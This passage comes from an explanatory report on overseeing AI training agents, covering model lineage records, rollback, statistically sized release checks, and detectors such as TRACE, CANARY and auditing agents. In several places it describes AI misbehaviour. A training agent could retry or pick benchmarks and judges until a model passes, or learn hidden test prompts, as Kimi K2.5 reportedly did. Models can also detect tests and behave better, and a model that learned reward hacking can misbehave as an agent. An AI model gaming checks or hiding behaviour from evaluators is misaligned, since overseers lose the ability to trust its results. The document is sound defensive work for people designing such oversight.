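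Most uploaders leave the field empty. *TensorDex* (2026) found lineage information for only 25.8% of the Hub's 2,751,212 model repositories in March 2026. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filled in missing entries and found that seven apparent patterns of reuse had begun earlier, with a merge or another fine-tune. An investigator who relied on the original entries could stop tracing at the wrong ancestor.

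Some of this information can be recovered from the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sample the same positions in each model, so that a merged model's sample y is approximately the same mixture as its weights. If x₀ is the sample from the common starting model and xᵢ are those from the possible parents, then

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

This reverses the merging formula, and a standard least-squares fit gives the proportions βᵢ. Subtracting x₀ is essential because fine-tuned versions of one model are nearly identical, and the fit would otherwise be mostly noise. On one public merge, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the published ones. The tool picked the right parent in all 13 test cases where the right parent was among the candidates.

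But the method needs samples from the right candidates, and it can't recover the data, the instruction or the approval. It also can't detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers without inheriting its weights. A company that runs its own registry can more simply reject any model that arrives without a complete record.

### Why keep abandoned runs?

The entry for earlier attempts shows the approver of support-v8 that five similar merges failed the safety test before this one passed by a single point, with 91%. Without that entry, the approver would see only the passing score. The sixth merge may be better, or it may have been lucky with the test's 400 requests. The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely a lucky pass becomes.

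Agents sometimes retry without a good reason. Chen's agents, for example, resubmitted unchanged methods. If the company had kept only successful runs, a resubmission like that would have looked the same as a first attempt.

An agent may also find an abandoned checkpoint in its storage and merge it into a new model. An investigator would then need to know how the checkpoint was made and why nobody released it.

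A company can delete the weights of a failed run after a few months and keep the hash, settings, data list and test results, which take up very little space. It shouldn't let the agent decide which runs count as failures. The platform can open a record when the agent submits a job and close it as completed, failed or cancelled. The testing machine can log every result with the hash of the checkpoint it tested.

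### Rolling back three descendants

Suppose that in December the company adds 100 requests about fraud to its safety tests. Customer support now uses support-v9, which does badly on them. The investigator follows the parents back and tests each one, along with the other models in the family:

| Model | How it was made | Fraud requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| reference | Approved starting model | 97% |
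| support-v6 | Fine-tuned from reference | 95% |
| support-v7 | Fine-tuned from reference | 58% |
| billing-v3 | Fine-tuned from reference | 96% |
| support-v8 | Merged from support-v7 and billing-v3 | 79% |
| support-v7-small | Quantized from support-v7 | 55% |
| support-v9 | Fine-tuned from support-v8 | 74% |

The fault first appears in support-v7. To find models that may have inherited it, the investigator searches the records for models with support-v7 as a parent and finds support-v8 and support-v7-small. Searching for children of those two adds support-v9, and a third search finds nothing new. The company should treat all three descendants as suspect until it has tested them, since further training or merging could have made the fault better or worse.

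It then removes support-v7 and the three descendants from the approved list. It also restarts the services that use them, because a model already in memory keeps running. Customer support has to go back to support-v6, because an ordinary rollback to the previous version would install support-v8, which has the same fault.

The data list for run 212, which produced support-v7, may reveal the cause. Suppose it includes a file of answers written by another model, and the same file's hash appears in the record of sales-v2. Sales-v2 doesn't descend from support-v7, so a search through parent models alone would miss it. OpenSSF describes a tool called GUAC that, once signed records exist, could automatically list every model trained on a dataset marked as bad. The company should also look for models trained on answers that support-v7 wrote, since a model can pass on some traits through data.

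The company has to rebuild the models in the order they were derived. It retrains support-v7 without the suspect file, tests it, and makes a new quantized copy. It can recompute the merge exactly, because support-v8 is half support-v7 and half billing-v3. It has to repeat the fine-tuning for support-v9 from the new merge, because every step of the original training depended on the faulty weights. All four rebuilt models have new hashes, so none of the old approvals apply to them.

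### Who reads the logs, and what do they contain?

A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it until customers complain. Software can do the routine checks, flagging missing parents, approvals that don't match the output's hash, and jobs that used data outside their limits. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a model according to its evidence. Their paper describes the design and a plan for testing it, but doesn't yet report how many bad models the gate would catch or how many good ones it would delay.

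The transcripts of a training agent's work can contain customer names, passwords or pieces of private conversations, especially if the agent printed training examples to check them. Copying the transcripts into a log that nobody can edit would make it very hard to delete a customer's data on request. It is better to put only their hashes in the permanent log and keep the transcripts in separate storage with restricted access and a deletion date.

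A hash can give away short, predictable data such as a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. But once the company deletes a transcript, an investigator can use the log only to prove that the transcript existed, not to read what the agent did.

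## How can tests catch a safety regression before release?

A release check is a test or review that a changed model must pass before anyone may use it. Its core is a comparison between the new model and the reference model, in five steps:

1. Fix the reference model. The owner names one approved checkpoint by its hash, and the training agent can't change that choice.
2. Prepare the new model in the exact form that users will get.
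3. Give both models the same prompts, and have the same judge score the answers.
4. Compare the results prompt by prompt, separately for each kind of risk.
5. Pass the new model, reject it, or refer it to a person.

The owner should choose the prompts, the largest acceptable drop in safety and the decision rule before seeing any results. Otherwise an agent reporting on its own model, or a team with a deadline, can pick whichever comparison looks best.

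### Testing the model that users will get

Companies often train a model in 16-bit form and serve a smaller, quantized version. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared quantized models with their originals on more than 20,000 benchmark questions. All three 4-bit models they tested were measurably less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.7 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. A bug in the serving software apparently caused this larger drop, since the same checkpoint did much better in another program. Kübler and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety, but testing only the original 16-bit models would have missed both losses.

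Whether a test catches a regression can also depend on the model's settings, such as whether step-by-step reasoning is on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, three quarters of them with subtly harmful answers. One test measured whether the model would decline chances to gain more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, the model did as well as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often.

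Something similar may happen after benign fine-tuning. With reasoning off, the version trained on correct advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model. With reasoning on, it refused them 9 points less often, which could be due to chance. This part of the test used only 35 requests, so the sizes of both drops are uncertain. But companies shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so the release check should cover every setting the application can use.

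Safety tests should also cover the languages customers use. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after one pass of fine-tuning on harmless Portuguese data, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. When the same model was fine-tuned in languages other than English, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English tests than before.

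### Five kinds of risk

| Risk | What to test | What counts as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Plain and disguised requests on many subjects | Carries out more of them |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refuses more of them |
| Agent actions | Tasks with simulated tools and files | Completes more harmful tasks or takes more unauthorised actions |
| Privacy leakage | Attempts to draw out records from the training data | Reveals more private details |
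| The new use | Mistakes that would hurt this application's users | Makes more of them |

XSTest, a public test set, combines the first two. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 that really are unsafe.

Testing a model with chat prompts is a poor substitute for testing its actions. Kaplan describes a model, studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), that became misaligned after learning to cheat in training. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Tests should also include ordinary tasks, since the model in Dixit's study leaked information without being asked to.

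To check for privacy leaks, testers can take a few hundred records from the fine-tuning data, give the beginning of each to both the new model and the reference model, and count how often each model supplies the private part. The reference model has never seen these records, so its score measures how often a model can guess the private details. The company can also plant invented customers with random account numbers in the training data. If the new model produces one of those numbers, it has almost certainly memorised it.

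The tests in the last row depend on the job. A hospital might test whether the model gives wrong doses, and an accounting firm might test whether it helps with invoice fraud. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the new task in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. A model trained to answer multiple-choice questions would then get harmful requests as multiple-choice questions. They cite a study in which this format got past models' refusals.

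Prepared prompts can only find problems that someone has thought of. A company with users can also replay their real conversations, with their consent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. For the kinds whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts.

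Its estimates of frequency were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. One kind of misbehaviour occurred 35 times per 100,000 conversations after release, 21 times as often as predicted. Replay also needs a lot of traffic. A company would have to replay about 8,500 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of misbehaviour that occurs 35 times per 100,000.

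Models can often detect tests and may behave better during them, so good results on any of these tests are weaker evidence about ordinary use than they appear.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the reference model carries out 2% of harmful requests, and the owner wants to notice a rise to 4%. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm on an unchanged model at most 5% of the time and detect the rise at least 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. If each model gets its own independent sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

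n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 prompts per model. A test with 400 prompts per model would reliably detect only a rise to about 6% or more.

Giving both models the same prompts makes the test more efficient, because some requests are harder to refuse than others and this difficulty affects both models. The formula becomes

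n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [D − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

D is the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models carries out the request. If the new model gets worse on 2.5% of the prompts and better on 0.5%, D is 3% and the test needs only about 580 prompts. If the two models' answers were unrelated, D would be 5.84% and the formula would give 1,140 again.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a test that uses only the requests on which the two models disagree. Suppose that out of 600 harmful requests, the new model carries out 15 that the reference refuses, and the reference carries out 3 that the new model refuses. If neither model were worse, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 15 or more going against the new model would be about 0.4%. Both models carry out 9 other requests, so the totals are 24 and 12. Comparing only those totals would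 give a probability of about 2%, which is weaker evidence from the same answers.

The paper also suggests dropping questions whose result rarely changes, which nearly halved one of its benchmarks. That makes sense for checking the accuracy of a quantized model, but it is risky for safety tests, because the retrained model may have started to carry out a request that the reference model always refuses.

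These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Kaplan had another model write six versions of each question and found that the similarity between them increased the variance of a comparison by up to three times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a reading test on which treating related questions as independent made the standard error look a third of its true size. If an agent rewords 50 requests until it has 1,140, the test may be little better than one with 50.

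Asking each question several times reduces only the error that comes from randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to get steadier results. The test would then measure the model at a setting that users don't get.

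For the most dangerous requests, an owner may want no failures at all. But a model that fails 1% of the time still has a chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that has no failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

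### Pass, reject or refer

A model should pass only if there is evidence that any loss of safety is small. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a large regression. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, for example, could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points.

Let w be the number of prompts on which the new model is worse than the reference, b the number on which it is better, and N the total. The estimated rise in attack success rate is d = (w − b)/N, and an approximate 90% interval is

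d ± 1.645 × √{[(w + b)/N − d²]/N}

Suppose the owner accepts a rise of at most 2 points. The new model passes if the whole interval is below 2, fails if the whole interval is above 2, and otherwise goes to a person. With 600 prompts:

| Worse on | Better on | Estimated rise (points) | 90% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 to 0.9 | Pass |
| 15 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Refer |
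| 40 | 3 | 6.2 | 4.4 to 7.9 | Reject |

In the middle case, the reviewer could read the 18 answers on which the models differed or ask for more prompts. A single answer can also justify referring a model, for instance if it contains working instructions for a bomb. The owner should decide beforehand who may waive a failed check.

The model has to pass separately for each kind of risk, because a single score can hide a regression in one of them. In Kaplan's first trial, a single score across seven kinds of behaviour hardly moved after harmful training, although the model had become about 18 points worse on one of them.

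Separate tests cause more false alarms. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this across all the comparisons someone runs, but the correction makes each test less sensitive. Since a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time and a missed regression reaches customers, we would rather add prompts than relax the tests.

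### Unstable results

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score can change for trivial reasons. They fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B carried out 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, even though the data and all other settings were the same. So if the agent repeats an approved run with a new seed, the new model needs its own check.

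Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times, and the variation was greater for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for racist abuse, one fine-tuned model criticised the user in one attempt and wrote the abuse in another. Testing each prompt only once can miss this kind of behaviour. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

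Temperature had a less consistent effect. The Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

It helps to run the reference model twice and compare the results, because any difference between the two runs is noise. Kaplan did this for every model and found significant differences about as often as chance would produce them. Kübler and colleagues found that an identical rerun at temperature 0 changed the result on 1.3% of questions, and moving to different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. These changes went in both directions and didn't make the model measurably worse, so a rule that rejects any changed answer would be too strict.

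### Judge error

Most release checks use another language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes. Kaplan argues that this matters less in a comparison, because errors that affect both models equally should largely cancel out. The measured attack success rate is

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose s is 90% and f is 3%. A true rate of 2% is then measured as 4.7%, and a true rate of 4% as 6.5%. Both measurements are too high, but the measured rise of 1.7 points is close to the true rise of 2 points.

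The argument fails if fine-tuning changes the kind of answer that the judge scores. If f doubles to 6% for the new model, its measured rate rises by 2.9 points to 7.7%, even though its true rate is still 2%.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a case like this when they trained Qwen3-4B on a science quiz in which every answer is a single letter. The model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. They looked at the answers from one such model and saw that it mostly responded to harmful requests with single characters. The judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, had marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The model had lost much of its ability to hold a conversation, but its single-character replies gave no help with the harmful requests.

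The choice of test can also reverse the result. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of clearly harmful requests. For the smallest Llama model, the share of answers judged harmful often fell while the share that complied with the request rose. An agent that is allowed to choose the benchmark or the judge can therefore influence whether a model appears to have become less safe.

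Pairing makes the judge's labels fairly quick to check. In the example with 600 prompts, a person should read the 18 pairs of answers on which the two models received different labels, plus a random sample of the other pairs in case the judge missed the same harmful answer from both models. Testers should count empty and nonsensical answers separately, because these could otherwise make a model look very safe. Kaplan's fine-tuned models often used up their whole token limit without answering.

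### What changes when an agent can try 20 times?

A person who retrains a model twice a year faces the release check twice. An agent can produce 20 checkpoints overnight and submit them all. If a bad checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing, and the 20 results are independent, the chance that at least one bad checkpoint passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Repeated attempts can get a model that falls short of the minimum through a test without any cheating. In the previous section's invented record, Support-v8 met its 90% minimum refusal rate on the sixth attempt. A model with a true refusal rate of 88% would refuse at least 90% of 400 test requests about 12% of the time. With six such models, the chance that at least one passes is slightly more than half.

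Real attempts are rarely independent. Twenty nearly identical models tested on the same fixed prompts will tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one lucky pass is below 88%. An agent can raise that chance if it learns from each failure which prompts to train on.

A hidden test set makes it harder for the agent to learn what the test contains and train on its contents. The agent gets a practice set that it can read and run without limit. The prompts used for the release decision stay on the testing machine, which returns only that decision. If the machine returned a score for each prompt, the agent could work out what the test contains and train on similar examples, much as Kimi K2.5 did with the medical grading criteria in PostTrainBench.

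Even a plain pass or fail gives the agent some information, so the owner should also limit the number of attempts. One way is to set an error budget. If the total chance of passing a bad model should be at most 10%, and the agent gets 20 attempts, each attempt may have an error rate of only

0.10 / 20 = 0.005

A check with an error rate of 0.5% needs more prompts than one with an error rate of 10% to avoid rejecting more good models. If the agent is limited to five attempts, each check could have an error rate of 2%. The agent can still train as many models as its compute budget allows, but it has to choose which ones to submit. The testing machine can reject a model whose hash matches one it has already tested, but the agent can get a different hash just by changing the random seed.

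The best protection is a fresh final test. The agent submits one checkpoint and can no longer change it. Testers then write new prompts, or draw them from an unused reserve, and run them once. If this test also passes bad models 10% of the time, the chance of releasing one falls from 88% to about 9%. Letting the agent submit a second and third candidate would raise that chance to as much as 27%, so an agent that fails should start over and then face a new final test.

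In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) test each proposed update on data that doctors collect after the manufacturer has submitted the update, so the manufacturer can't have fitted it to the test. For a chatbot, recent customer requests could serve the same purpose. The requests can go into the practice set once testers have used them.

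### Ten small losses

An agent that updates a model every week can gradually make it less safe, even if every update passes an honestly run test. Suppose the original model refuses 98% of harmful requests, each update lowers that rate by one percentage point, and the test allows a drop of up to two points per update. For simplicity, assume the test measures these rates exactly.

| Update | Refusal rate | Loss from previous version | Result | Loss from original | Result |
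|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1 point | Pass | 1 point | Pass |
| 2 | 96% | 1 point | Pass | 2 points | Pass |
| 3 | 95% | 1 point | Pass | 3 points | Fail |
| 5 | 93% | 1 point | Pass | 5 points | Fail |
| 10 | 88% | 1 point | Pass | 10 points | Fail |

Ten successive updates each pass a safety test that compares the model with its previous version, but over the series, the share of harmful requests the model carries out rises from 2% to 12%. Comparing each update with the original model stops the process at the third update.

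Comparing the model with the original also takes far fewer prompts once the losses have added up. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 independent prompts per model, but a rise from 2% to 12% takes about 100.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Each new drug can be slightly worse than the last and still count as "not inferior" to it. Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for software that diagnoses disease. Each update made one of two measures 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version let both measures decline. A fine-tuned chatbot could decline in the same way if one update made it better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones, the next did the reverse, and so on.

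Comparing updates only with the original version also has a weakness, because it allows the software to lose everything it has gained. A rule that did this performed badly in another simulation, in which updates first improved the software and then alternately made it worse and better. Feng and colleagues' stricter rules require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. A company could get most of the benefit by keeping two reference models, the original and the safest version since.

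Their rules also use an error budget like the one above to limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these guarantees depend on the data staying the same over time. A company's customers may start asking about new subjects or using new tricks. When testers add prompts for these, they should also run them on the reference models, or the old and new scores won't be comparable.

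### Models that keep training after release

Some developers want models that keep learning while people use them. The release check would then test a checkpoint that may be out of date within days. A developer can choose training data with safety in mind before release, but a deployed model learns whatever behavior its work rewards. A sales assistant, for example, might gradually become more manipulative without anyone training it to.

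The usefulness of the original test result depends on how far the model can move from the tested checkpoint. If the system limits both the size of each update and the total distance from that checkpoint, the result remains some guide, although even a small change in the weights can do damage. Without such limits, the model can end up arbitrarily far from it. Testing the model regularly in service helps, but it takes more resources and may find a problem only after users have encountered it.

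Stored memories also make testing harder, because an agent that has worked for months may act on a long history of earlier tasks that testers can't easily reproduce before release. If the agent keeps what it has learned as text, a reviewer can at least read or delete it, which nobody can do with a change spread over billions of weights.

A company can avoid much of this by training a copy of the model. The model that serves customers stays fixed while the copy learns from the day's work, and the copy replaces it only after passing a release check against the original reference model. The check delays each improvement. Daily updates would also require 365 checks a year, so the company would need a steady supply of fresh prompts and a much lower error rate for each check.

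## What can data screening, weight comparison and auditing agents add?

Data screening, weight comparison and auditing agents can reveal some changes that the prompts in a release check don't cover. But researchers designed most of these methods to catch deliberate attacks and have seldom tested them on the accidental damage that a training agent is more likely to cause.

### Scoring examples before training

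Damaging examples can look harmless, as He's maths problems did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a way to score each example by the change it would make to the weights.

The researchers first trained one copy of a model on 3,000 harmful examples. Subtracting the original weights gave them a danger direction, the way the weights move when a model learns to do harm. A second copy, trained to prefer safe answers, gave them a safety direction. They then calculated how a single training step on one example would move the weights, and compared this movement with both directions:

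score = Σ (uₘ·dₘ − uₘ·sₘ)

The sum runs over the matrices that LoRA adapts. For matrix m, uₘ is the movement, dₘ the danger direction and sₘ the safety direction, all scaled to length 1. If the first product is 0.03 and the second −0.01, that matrix adds 0.04 to the example's score. Without the scaling, examples with short answers scored high whether or not they did much damage.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked examples from Dolly and Alpaca and took five groups of 1,000, from the top of the ranking to the bottom. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards, in percent.

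| Model | Data | Highest scores | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| | Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| | Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| | Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

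The researchers also repeated the test with a danger direction built from a different harmful dataset. Across both versions, the rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 cases. With He's gradient-based ranking, it did so in one of six cases. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the examples that He's method ranked most dangerous led to a rate of 3.5%, and those it ranked safest led to 15.6%.

A much simpler method, in which an existing model rated how safe each example looked, came closer to matching the new scores. The average gap between its top and bottom groups was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the new scores, but it usually put the middle groups in the wrong order.

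Scores from a small model can help screen data for a larger one. When the researchers scored examples with Qwen3-8B and trained Qwen3-32B on each group, the attack success rate fell steadily from 28.9% for the highest-scoring group to 2.0% for the lowest. But even when the ranking is correct, the lowest-scoring group may not be safe. Llama-3.1-8B still had an attack success rate of 28.0% after training on the group that Qwen3-8B scored lowest.

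The scores also depend on the model weights used to calculate them. When the researchers started from a less sensitive point, the top group the method picked led to a rate of only 38.4% on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, down from 71.3%. The method had therefore missed many of the worst examples.

Tracking movement in the danger direction during training might also warn an overseer before most of the damage occurs, although the researchers did not test it as an alarm. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its weights first moved quickly in that direction while its safety score, from a separate rating model, fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.

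### What data screening misses

A method that scores examples one at a time can miss effects that come from the whole dataset. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Adding clean data isn't a reliable remedy either, because the clean data can strengthen the effect of a poisoned set (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026).

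A company therefore can't assume that diluting a doubtful dataset in a larger one makes it safe. Screening can still cheaply remove obviously bad data before a training run, but a model trained on screened data needs the same release check as any other.

### Reading the change in the weights

After training, an overseer can compare the new weights with the old. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, a method that does this without running either model or seeing the training data. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) An owner could use it on a model from elsewhere whose training data is unknown, if the original weights are available.

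TRACE needs reference updates to compare with. Bao and colleagues trained copies of each model on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary chat, maths and coding. They averaged the weight changes from the first kind to get H, the harmful reference. N, the harmless reference, gives equal weight to the other two kinds. For an unknown model with weight change ΔW, TRACE finds the best fit

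ΔW ≈ aH + bN, with a and b at least zero

and calculates

score = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score places the update between the two references, much as modelDNA estimates how much each parent contributed to a merged model. A score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and later on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. From the four smaller models, they made 760 checkpoints with harmful shares from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the TRACE score was at least 0.986 for every model (1 is a perfect ordering).

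They measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Harmful share of training data | TRACE, against ordinary training | TRACE, against refusal training | Size of the weight change alone, against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 | 0.500 |
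| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.513 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.605 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.665 |

In the comparison with refusal training, both checkpoints in each pair had trained on the same harmful requests with the same settings, and only the answers differed. TRACE must therefore be detecting what the model learned to do with those requests, not their subject matter.

Most of the controlled runs used only 100 training examples. But TRACE also ordered the checkpoints almost perfectly when Bao and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on 10,000 varied examples, up to 10% of which were harmful.

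The method works much worse on kinds of harm its references don't cover. On backdoored models, its AUROC was 0.232, far worse than guessing, because it tended to score them below clean ones. Adding reference updates from backdoored models raised the AUROC to 0.721. An overseer would therefore have to anticipate each kind of harmful training and build references for it.

### Can it detect harmless data that erodes safety?

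Nobody has shown that TRACE can detect when harmless-looking training data removes a model's refusals, and its design gives reason to doubt that it can. TRACE treats ordinary training as part of its harmless reference. If maths examples remove a model's refusals but change the weights much as other maths examples do, the model would probably get a low score.

One of Bao's experiments bears on this indirectly. It measured attack success rates for 300 checkpoints from all three kinds of training and found that they correlated with TRACE scores at between 0.72 and 0.93. Much of that correlation came from the difference between harmful and harmless training. Controlling for the kind and length of training reduced the correlations to 0.52 for Llama, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.30 for OLMo and −0.18 for Mistral. The score may indicate safety loss within one kind of training, but not reliably enough to approve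 a model.

A direct test would compare the scores of the models that Guo or He damaged with harmless examples against those of models that stayed safe after training on harmless data. An owner would also need a separate threshold for each model, because typical scores vary with the model and the learning rate.

### Comparing internal activity

Weights stay the same from one request to the next, but activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing text, depend on the input. An overseer can give the same text x to the reference model and the changed model and subtract one set of activations from the other:

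δ(x) = h_new(x) − h_ref(x)

The text doesn't have to be harmful. One method, explained in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), averages δ over the first few tokens of generic text unrelated to the fine-tuning. A language model then reads the result, translated into words, and describes what the changed model was trained to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced this method in a study of models trained for one narrow purpose. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the models' scores for the next token, arguing that earlier comparison methods either need too much computation or struggle with more complex fine-tuning.

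Some reported detection rates are extremely high. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses a second network to break the model's activations into simpler features, discards those that mainly reflect writing style, and measures how much the rest have changed. It reports an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1% of the training examples are harmful, a level at which the model's answers still look normal.

Bao and colleagues got much weaker results when they rebuilt CANARY and ran it on their own checkpoints. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73 in their four main tests, and 0.548 with 1% harmful data. They worked from the published description because no official code was available, so their version may differ from Parekh's. Still, a company shouldn't rely on the perfect score until someone reproduces it.

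Other results are hard to compare because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out, researchers evaluate one method by how many suspicious inputs it flags and another by how well an agent describes the whole model. Results also depend on how someone removed the safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found that different techniques change the activations in different ways, and that activation analysis detects only some of these techniques.

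### Asking the changed model what changed

The best evidence on unintended safety loss comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had published on Hugging Face. They gave each resulting model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and measured whether it had become safer or riskier than the original model.

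They then trained an introspection adapter, another add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its own behaviour has changed. Their version takes the original model's activations and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs. For each category, the model had to say whether it had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

| Models and categories in the test | Model | Always giving the commonest answer (%) | Fine-tuned model without the adapter (%) | With the adapter (%) |
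|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 12.9 | 72.6 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 53.7 | 29.4 | 60.6 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4 | 22.3 | 56.3 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 51.0 | 31.8 | 51.9 |

Simply asking a fine-tuned model whether it has become less safe is useless. The adapter helps, but it beats always guessing the most common answer by only seven or eight points in three cases and by one point in the fourth. The final test set was also small, with only about a tenth of the 213 fine-tuned models. A company could use the adapter to decide which models to test first, but the adapter would miss too many regressions to replace the tests.

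Another approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain much of the original information. This technique helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

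Anthropic wants tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, partly because its models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. However, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### An agent that investigates the training job

An auditing agent is an AI agent that examines a model, and sometimes its training data, for signs of harmful change. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, it can choose tests for the model based on anything suspicious in the data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes one built for companies that let customers fine-tune their models.

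The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. It had six tools:

- view individual training examples
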